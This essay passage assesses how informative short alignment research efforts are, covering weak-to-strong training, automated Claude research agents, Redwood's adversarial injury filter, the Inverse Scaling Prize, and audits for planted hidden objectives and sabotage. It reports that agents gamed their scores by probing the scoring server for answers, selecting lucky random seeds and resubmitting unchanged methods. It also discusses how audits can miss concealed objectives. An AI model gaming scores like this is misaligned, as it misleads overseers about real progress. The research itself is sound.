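The study also compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student could not predict them and became much more accurate than its supervisor. When the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its answers almost exactly and barely improved on them. The success of the main experiment therefore depended on small models making mistakes that large models find hard to copy. People's mistakes aren't random, but the experiments don't show whether large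 models would find them hard or easy to copy.

The other worry is that pretraining may already have supplied the answers. People have discussed simple science questions and moral dilemmas online for years, and GPT-4 had probably read questions much like those in the tests. On many of the language tasks, putting five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models, so this knowledge was easy to draw out. If a superhuman model works out something that no person has written down, getting it to use that knowledge may be much harder.

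The team replied with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time. The students were built on DINO models, which had learned from pictures without labels. The better student reached 64.2 percent, against a ceiling of 74.9 percent, for a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can beat its supervisor even if its pretraining contained no answers. But the task was to recognise things that people can also recognise. Pictures of the same kind of object have a lot in common whether or not anyone labels them, and knowledge beyond human ability may not be organised so conveniently.

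In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of copies of open language models, saved at different stages of pretraining. Students from early stages failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones could, and the change was fairly abrupt. This supports the original explanation that weak labels draw out what a model has already learned. It also means that the method depends, as feared, on pretraining having made the relevant knowledge accessible.

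### A replication with other models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models from two different companies, using Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets; the other four were so easy that every model got nearly perfect scores. OpenAI's models had all shared the same general design and pretraining data, so the replication was a useful check that the effect didn't depend on those similarities.

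The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. EleutherAI had expected only a small effect, since OpenAI's results show little benefit for models of about these sizes. Training a fresh student on the first student's answers didn't give consistent gains, and neither did removing examples where a simple probe disagreed with the supervisor.

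Results varied so much between datasets that EleutherAI thought people would have to check whether a superhuman model had generalized as they hoped. That check would require something more reliable than the judgements used to train the model. The researchers in these studies could calculate PGR only because they already had the correct answers.

### Why a student may fail to copy mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proved that a student can outperform its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisor is only a rule that labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible".

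This rule mislabels "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive. A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly, mistakes included. A student that represents meaning will treat that review as very similar to "a horrible waste of two hours", which the rule correctly labels negative, so it can't easily give the two reviews different labels. If most of the similar reviews have correct labels, the student matches more labels by calling all of them negative, and so corrects the mistake.

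The proof therefore assumes that mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. Lang and colleagues found some evidence that real data meet these conditions. The theory also fits the experiment in which the student could read its supervisor's opinion. The opinion makes a mislabelled question look different from its neighbours, so the student can copy the mistake without getting anything else wrong.

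Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how large the improvement should be when the answers are numbers. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

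The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Of all the sets of answers the student could give, training finds the one closest to the supervisor's. If the student could give the true answers, and could also give any mixture of two sets it could give, then the lines from the trained student's answers to the supervisor's answers and to the true ones meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

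People can measure the misfit without knowing the correct answers, but using it as the check that EleutherAI wanted relies on an assumption. The theorem assumes that the student could express the truth, or something very close to it, with only simple adjustments to what it learned in pretraining. For a question beyond human ability, whether the student could do this is one of the things people would most need to find out.

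### Handing the problem to Claude

Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who worked on the OpenAI study, later took part in an Anthropic project that gave the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's student models had done worst.

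Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Each agent could write code, train models, share findings on a forum and send its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Making them follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their performance, because they no longer ran small tests before committing to large ones.

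The comparison with people is uneven, since the two researchers tuned existing methods and had far fewer hours than the agents. But agents are useful partly because 800 hours of their work costs so little.

One of the methods they found estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong:

1. Ask the strong model, before any fine-tuning, which reply is better. Repeat this with several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and turn the results into a probability.
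2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, using its confidence, the strong model's confidence, and whether the two agree.
3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule to get a new label.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on the new labels, use its improved predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model thinks there is an 80 percent chance that reply B is better, but the supervisor chooses A. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time on examples like this one, the probability that B is better is

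(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73,

so the new label favours B. If the supervisor is right 95 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 0.17 and the label stays with A. The confidence loss gives the student's opinion the same weight on every example, whereas this method gives it more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. It reached a PGR of 0.78. Another method, which used contrast-consistent search to decide which labels to trust, reached 0.93.

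### Agents that gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to pick that answer. In a coding task, where the strong model had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs. They also worked out which AI model had probably written each program, and which of those models tended to write correct ones.

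Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent could change one answer at a time and see whether its PGR went up. Others trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next set. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. Limiting submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

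Anthropic disqualified entries in which it detected cheating, and the team chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest to game. But the agents could check their ideas against the test data as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably somewhat overestimates how well the method would do on new data of the same kind.

Trying the methods on other tasks was a better test. The team adjusted the methods' settings but did not change how they worked. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. Another leading method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

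### The trial at production scale

Wen and colleagues also tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and preference data. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's judgments of which reply was better were too weak to correct many labels. The team got those judgments in only one simple way, and suspects that letting the model reason before answering might have worked better.

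Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, the method tested was the one that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tried at this scale. The failure suggests that a high PGR on two small models is a poor guide to what a developer would gain, but one attempt with one method isn't strong evidence that the approach can't work on large models. Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

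The April study makes the problem more tractable mainly in that people can now run useful experiments on it. Agents can test hundreds of ideas about weak-to-strong training for less than many research projects spend on a single experiment, and Anthropic expects that the hard part will become designing tests the agents can't game. The study gives moderate evidence that particular methods work, at least for small models on some tasks. It should hardly change anyone's estimate of the chance that a solution exists for superhuman models, because the agents improved their methods by checking them against correct answers, which nobody will have for the questions that matter most.

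### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, choosing ten kinds of misbehaviour for which good benchmarks existed. Those benchmarks, rather than labels from a weaker model, decided whether a method had worked, so this was not a weak-to-strong experiment. The researchers chose such problems partly because an agent's mistakes could go unnoticed in work that only people can judge, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

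For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read about earlier methods, wrote a short paper describing its own, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It wasn't allowed to use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour, and another AI system checked its code for violations. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

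The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result an agent closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these fractions into a score with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. The best methods did very well on some failures and made modest progress on others.

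| Failure | What the model does | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
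| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Each failure had one more benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and to nearly all the automated audits. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

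For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had only resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

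The researchers then tried a production model again. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the distance to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This was much better than April's result, though the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had chosen its best solution using the same audit. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), fits the evidence more closely.

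## Do other brief efforts and open calls show the same pattern?

People remember the ELK contest, the first sparse autoencoders, the early debates and the weak-to-strong study partly because each changed opinions. Counting only efforts like these makes short efforts seem more informative than they usually are. Three others are useful for comparison: a project to build a filter that catches every description of an injury, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and a game in which teams searched a model for an objective that researchers had planted.

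### A filter that should never fail

In 2021 Redwood Research began a project to test whether training could make an AI system almost perfectly reliable. Ordinary training makes failures rare, but in some settings a single failure could be catastrophic. One remedy is adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that make a system fail and developers then train it on those inputs.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this on a simple task. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then estimated how likely the new sentence was to describe an injury, and rejected it if the estimate was too high. The team hoped to train a classifier that never let an injury through.

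The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages. Contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier would accept, and the team added these to the training data, along with GPT-3's paraphrases of them. Later the team gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. In one passage that fooled the original classifier, a character tells the narrator to look at their hand, and adds that it is the only one they have.

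The team measured how many minutes contractors needed, on average, to find a failure.

| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| With the tool | 13 | 26 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work of breaking the classifier. One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure.

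The final classifier missed only two of 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 passages of ordinary text, the same number as the original classifier. The team had set both to reject any passage with more than about a 0.2 percent chance of describing an injury, and this strictness explains most of their reliability. It also made them reject about a quarter of harmless passages, although people liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. The test was too small to show a modest improvement. If adversarial training had reduced the true rate from two misses per 100,000 passages to one, a test of that size would still have found two or more misses about 26 percent of the time.

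Members of the team had been more optimistic before they took some of these measurements. One guessed that a person without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure in the final classifier, and that the tool sped up attacks about tenfold. Contractors without the tool needed 44 minutes, and the tool made them only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guess was about clear failures and most of the injuries the contractors found were borderline. But a researcher using the tool later took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1 percent chance of describing an injury.

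In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris tells his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that the team's first write-up made the project sound more successful than it was. After several people complained, the team apologised in a follow-up and drew more cautious conclusions. Shlegeris says Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff at the time and felt pressure to look strong, which he regrets. This is a reason to be careful with estimates that come only from the people who ran an effort.

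The team also didn't claim in the follow-up to have shown that adversarial training fails, and still considered it one of the most promising ways to prevent catastrophic failures. The classifier was too small to learn most of the adversarial examples. The team had also retrained it only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could repeat the same tricks. Many of the remaining failures happened because the classifier didn't understand the passage, and such failures reveal little about a capable system that misbehaves on purpose.

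This short effort failed and hardly changed the estimate, and a simple calculation supports the team's reaction. Suppose a method has a 30 percent chance of being workable, and an inexperienced team would fail 90 percent of the time if the method is workable and 98 percent of the time if it isn't. A failure then lowers the chance that the method is workable only to about 28 percent.

Shlegeris now says the project went "surprisingly badly" and has had little influence. A researcher told him that it mostly hadn't helped with Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a later system for blocking harmful requests and answers. He wishes the team had expected its first project of this kind to go badly and chosen one that took a month. Instead, about six people worked on it at first, and more joined over the next six months. In late 2021 Redwood decided that the project had gone well and divided its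 research between adversarial training and interpretability, a judgement Shlegeris now thinks was premature.

### Tasks that larger models do worse

Language models usually get better at a task as developers make them larger and train them on more text. A task shows inverse scaling if larger models do worse at it. Such tasks matter for alignment because they might reveal cases where training models to predict text encourages behaviour people don't want, and where larger models would make the problem worse.

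The Inverse Scaling Prize invited people to find such tasks between June and October 2022. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 submissions over two rounds. The organisers offered up to ten prizes of $5,000, five of $20,000 and one of $100,000. They tested entries on several families of models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of a single public model. They also had people answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and these answers matched the official ones at least 98 percent of the time.

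The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize awarded 11 prizes of $5,000, one more than planned, but none of the larger prizes, because no entry showed convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world. The ELK contest also had no top-prize winner, though for a different reason. *Inverse scaling prize second round winners* reports that the organisers had not found a robust problem, important in the long term, that deserved the grand prize.

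Some of the trends soon reversed. In November 2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* reported tests of the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with far more computation than any model in the contest. As the models got larger, performance fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks. McKenzie and colleagues count seven, but point out that on three of these the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4, released after the contest, also had mixed results.

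| Task | What the model had to do | What happened in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not by how it turned out | Accuracy fell from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, then reached 100 percent in GPT-4 |
| Modus tollens | Accept that someone without a dog has no pet, if having a pet would mean having a dog | Accuracy fell from near 100 percent to near zero in most families, but GPT-4 was nearly perfect |
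| Memo trap | End a famous saying with a different word | GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Prompt injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Models improved at first, then got worse |

McKenzie and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to an easier task within the harder one. One entry asked which of two animals a beagle is *not* a type of, a dog or a pigeon. A small model can't handle the format, so it answers at random and is right about half the time. A larger model can identify a beagle as a dog but ignores the "not", so it is wrong nearly every time. A model that also accounts for the "not" will answer correctly. On this account, a falling score can be a sign that models have learned the easier task but not the harder one.

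Performance on prompt injection, by contrast, rose with model size and then fell. The smallest models couldn't reliably copy a sentence that contained a command. Somewhat larger models could, but still larger ones began to obey the command because they were better at following instructions. McKenzie and colleagues thought the problem would probably persist unless developers changed how models distinguish instructions from other text. In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers still considered it serious enough to include among the ten failures they gave to AI agents.

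Adding one worked example to the prompt also removed many of the bad trends, and none of the 11 tasks then showed a simple decline on PaLM. An organiser of the contest had objected to an early version of that comparison, because a worked example can be a large hint and the contest had tested some of the tasks without one. The objection matters for judging whether scale alone fixes the problem, but it matters less to a developer who only wants the model to answer correctly.

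The contest changed people's views about extrapolation more than about alignment. Its organisers concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. One reader thought the first round's trends were very unlikely to continue forever, because the tasks exposed a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. Someone who reasoned this way would have learned little from the reversals. Another reader, commenting on the second-round announcement, was surprised that hardly anyone treated the modus tollens result as major evidence about whether language models can reason. One reason for caution was that every correct answer in that task was "yes", so a model with a slight preference for one answer could score either 100 percent or zero.

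The same caution applies to encouraging trends. In the weak-to-strong study, part of the case for optimism was that larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize shows that a trend across several model sizes can be misleading, though it gives no reason to think that this particular trend will reverse.

### Searching for a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a different kind of test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One group trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model. Because the first group knew the objective, they could tell whether an audit had succeeded, which nobody can do with an ordinary model.

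Three of the four teams found the objective. This showed that an audit could work, but four teams are too few to estimate reliably how often it would. Assuming other teams are equally skilled, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 19 to 99 percent. The same people also can't repeat the audit, because they already know the answer.

AI agents can play as often as researchers like. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools solved the same game in 13 percent of its attempts. It often fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a tool that searched the training data by meaning were essential to winning. The researchers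 warned that the agent might do worse elsewhere because they had used this game to develop it.

That finding about tools came from a single model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to study this more generally. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained each behaviour into models using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four models for each behaviour.

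An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of its average success rates.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
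| A helper that wrote the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't need access to the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model, whereas interpretability had been essential in the original game. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't pick out the important results, or failed to turn them into a good guess. A low score may therefore reflect the agent's limits as well as the tool's.

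The success of an audit depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained with documents. It helped much less on models trained with demonstrations, and most of that benefit disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed the idea of document training from the original game, so the model in that game may have been unusually easy to audit.

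Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the automated auditor's first trial, in which it started from 111 instructions and found deception and other unwanted behaviour across 14 leading models. In the AuditBench tests, Petri's records helped the agent detect excessive deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 attempts with them and 17 without. But they made it worse at detecting a hidden concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 attempts with them and 60 without. An auditor that finds many problems in real models can still miss others, and researchers can count the misses only when they plant the behaviour.

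*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested the audits that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't accuse either of two harmless ones. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result is good evidence that an audit would catch open sabotage, but it can't show whether an audit would catch a model that was trying to conceal it.

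The original game is still a useful way to measure progress, and researchers have since adapted it to other problems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), for example, applies it to models that deliberately underperform. The original game's three successes out of four were much less useful for predicting how often audits work, because success rates have depended heavily on the auditor, the tools and how the model was trained. Nobody knows which of the 56 models a naturally deceptive one would resemble.

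### Efforts that left little trace

Contests that change no one's estimate are hard to find because people have little reason to write about them. One candidate is an early AI Alignment Prize, which ran for two months and received more than 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *Announcement*, called it a success and raised the total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000 because the entries were more numerous and better than they had hoped. They were judging the entries, not whether any particular problem now looked easier, so the prize is only a weak example of a contest that left estimates unchanged.

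Unpublished results can distort estimates much more. Suppose ten groups each spend a month on a different method for the same problem, and either all ten methods work or none does. As in the earlier example of a month's trial, a working method looks promising with probability 0.6, and a failing one with probability 0.2. If none of the methods works, at least one group will still get a promising result with probability 0.89. If groups publish only promising results, and a reader learns only that at least one group has one, the reader's estimate that the methods work should rise from 0.3 to about 0.32. A promising result from a single group that would have published either way should raise it from 0.3 to 0.56.

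Redwood's interpretability research is a case of missing evidence, since Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that most of it was never published. Greenblatt tried to explain how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this choice because it has a large effect on how well such models predict text, not because he expected it to be easy to explain. He found a great many small rules that added to or corrected one another, and no simple way to write them down.

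At about the same time, Redwood developed a way to score explanations of what a network does and applied it to several of other researchers' explanations, which received unimpressive scores. By late 2022 these results had made Shlegeris and his colleagues considerably less hopeful about interpretability, just as Conjecture was posting its first results from sparse autoencoders. Greenblatt thinks researchers often choose behaviours that are easy to explain and then mistake part of a mechanism for the whole.

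Greenblatt's own evidence came from very small models, some with an unusual design that made them easier to take apart, and he doesn't assume that all of it applies to larger ones. But the people who became optimistic about interpretability in 2023 had mostly seen the features that researchers could name, and didn't know that he had spent months on two common words without finding a short explanation.

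## What separates a short effort that informs from one that misleads?

The efforts described so far differ widely in length and cost, but neither explains which of them gave a dependable estimate.

| Effort | Time and cost | What people tested | What they found | Whose estimate moved | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize round, 2022 | About six weeks; $274,000 in prizes | Ideas on paper, against imagined worst cases | 32 of 197 proposals won prizes, none of them the top prize | No clear change; Mark Xu then put a full solution at about one third | Still open; ARC now works on explaining networks |
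| First sparse autoencoders, 2022–23 | A preliminary report by three people, then ten months to Anthropic's study | Recovering planted features; reading features in small models | Nearly all planted features recovered; features easier to read than neurons | Anthropic's team, Neel Nanda and others, upwards | Dictionaries scaled up, but simple probes detected harmful requests better |
| Debate with people, 2019 | About six months | Physics questions, with people as debaters | Arguments with an error that neither debater could find | Barnes and Christiano, downwards | Held up for fragile arguments; newer rules handle robust ones |
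| Weak-to-strong study, 2023 | One OpenAI team, with models up to GPT-4 | Training strong models on weak models' labels | Students usually beat their supervisors, but only slightly on chat preferences | OpenAI's team, upwards, mainly about running useful experiments | Experiments multiplied; one trial on a production model gave no clear gain |
| Redwood's injury filter, 2021–22 | Six months or more; about six people at first | Adversarial training | The filter became about twice as hard to break | Redwood's team, upwards and then back | Little influence on later work |
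| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Four months; $55,000 in prizes | Tasks that larger models do worse | 11 winning tasks | Organisers and readers, about extrapolating trends | Most of the trends reversed in larger models |
| Auditing game, 2025 | Four teams, one model | Finding a planted objective | Three teams found it | Nobody gave a figure | Success varied widely across 56 later models |

The pessimistic estimate from the debate experiments has needed the least correction, far less than the hopes that followed the first sparse autoencoders.

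### What might explain the difference

One possible difference is whether the researchers knew the right answer. In the auditing game they had planted the objective, and in Conjecture's artificial data they had planted the features, so they could measure exactly how well a method had done. But Conjecture's success was a poor guide to results on real networks, and most autoencoder designs did badly when Korznikov and colleagues planted features in less convenient data. Researchers need known answers to notice that a method has failed, but they can't use them to judge whether the test resembles the real task.

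The choice of baseline, the simpler method that a new one has to beat, separates the cases better. In 2023 Anthropic compared its features with individual neurons, and the features did much better. In 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared features with linear probes, and the features did worse. Debate likewise looked much better compared with a consultant who lied half of the time than it would have compared with a mostly honest one. Beating a strong baseline is better evidence because a poor method seldom does it. The comparison can also be informative when the new method loses. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probes did, and now expect them to be useful for monitoring advanced models with little compute.

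Deciding in advance what will count as success takes almost no effort and can make the result easier to interpret. OpenAI's debate team set a demanding target for its judges' accuracy, which made it hard to mistake a partial improvement for a solution. ARC and the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize had both announced what their top prizes required, so the lack of winners is informative. But Redwood had a clear target too, and its first write-up still overstated the project's success. A target can also be too low. ARC's smaller prizes didn't require a solution, so the 32 it awarded are weak evidence that anyone was close to one.

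Resemblance to the real problem matters more than I would have guessed from the attention researchers give it.

Lying seemed extremely difficult in the first debate games, which were decided by single pixels, but not in the debates about physics. In the weak-to-strong study, students recovered much more of the performance gap on public language questions than on chat preferences, the task closest to what developers do. However, nobody can measure how closely a test resembles a problem in systems that don't exist yet. Even for current models, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes automated audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

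A short effort can rarely show whether a result will carry over to larger models, and results from small models can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Most of the bad trends in the Inverse Scaling Prize reversed in larger models. One of the AI agents' weak-to-strong methods worked well on a small model but gave no measurable benefit when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' ideas that relied on learning from rewards or from examples in the prompt mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough. Wen and colleagues think these ideas might work on larger models, so a failure on a small model can lead people to abandon a good method.

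The debate experiments do badly on several of these criteria. They had no baseline, the team stopped collecting judgements for statistical comparison, and no AI system took part. Their conclusion has lasted mainly because the team worked out why the debates failed. The team could describe how to build an argument with an error that neither debater could find, and the method didn't depend on physics or on the particular people. Theorists could therefore study the same obstacle and prove how far it extends. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't tell why probes on autoencoder features had failed, and people still disagree about what their result means.

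### Easy tests and hard tests

A short effort may show that a method can work under favorable conditions, by succeeding on a toy problem, or that it can fail, by finding a worst-case counterexample. Either result can be correct and still provide little evidence about whether the method will work in practice.

The table compares a very easy test and a very hard one with the month-long trial from the earlier example, in which the method had a 0.3 chance of working. All the probabilities are invented.

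| Test | Chance of passing if the method works | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month's trial | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Very easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Very hard | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The easy test has a very high false-positive rate, so passing it hardly changes the estimate, but failing it should lower the estimate. The hard test has a very low false-positive rate, so a pass would raise the estimate considerably. Failing it means little, because nearly every method does, including those that work in practice.

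Conjecture's autoencoders passed a test that was fairly easy, at least as evidence about language models, and most ELK proposals failed a very hard one, in which ARC could imagine almost any predictor it liked. Neither result should have changed anyone's estimate of practical success much. But ARC was asking whether a method works in every possible case, and one sound counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't.

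The debate experiments were closer to an easy test that debate failed. The questions had known answers, the honest debaters understood the subject, and the team kept changing the rules to help them. If debate couldn't reliably reach the right answer under those conditions, people had good reason to doubt it would on harder questions.

People can also disagree about how hard a test is. Sam Marks thought that even a perfect autoencoder might have failed DeepMind's test on harmful requests. But Smith and colleagues also made a broader argument, that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they clearly beat simpler methods.

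### Publishing before the work is finished

Lee Sharkey later reviewed Conjecture's 2022 report, which he co-wrote, and estimated that it had brought progress in this area of interpretability forward by 0.1 to 4 months. Two teams, one of which he supervised, had gone on to use sparse autoencoders in parallel. He thought this partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results", which had attracted criticism, and he pointed out that some of the policy's benefits take a long time to appear.

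The low end of Sharkey's range, about three days, is plausible if others were about to try the same method, and Anthropic was already working along similar lines. When he wrote the review, he expected autoencoders to remain a central method for the foreseeable future. Bringing the work forward is worth less if the field then put too much effort into it, as DeepMind's team came to suspect.

Sharkey also had regrets, mainly about the tentative figure of more than 100,000 features. The report included many qualifications, including advice to take the plot behind the figure "with a very heavy pinch of salt", but his impression was that many people still read too much into it. He thought he could have avoided this by leaving out the number or all of the language-model results.

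A few months later, the same researchers' estimate for a smaller model implied far less crowding. The two models aren't directly comparable, but someone deciding whether to work on autoencoders could easily have taken the first estimate as a reason not to.

Conjecture could have published the finding about artificial data without the number. Other researchers needed to know that a simple method recovered the planted features, and they could check that within days or weeks. The number was much harder to check and easy to repeat without the warnings.

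### Moving people without changing their minds

A sceptic might say that short efforts change what people work on much more than they change beliefs about tractability. The ELK contest fits this description fairly well, since the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran it partly to draw people into the work. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal in the first round and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another, according to ARC's announcement. An undated LessWrong page, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, lists him as one of ARC's three researchers, though he may have joined for reasons unrelated to the contest. The original ELK report also helped ARC recruit, since *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* used it to describe the theory team's agenda to applicants.

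The prize money understates how much work entrants did. One successful entrant spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. If the average proposal took only ten hours, all 197 together took almost 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

Sparse autoencoders drew more attention. Between April and November 2023, at least ten follow-up posts, including replications, explanations and proposals for further work, linked to Conjecture's report. Funding for interpretability also grew.

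A researcher who is almost indifferent between two problems can reasonably switch after a small change in belief. An early result may also provide code and a clear first experiment, which makes the work easier to start even if it is no more likely to succeed.

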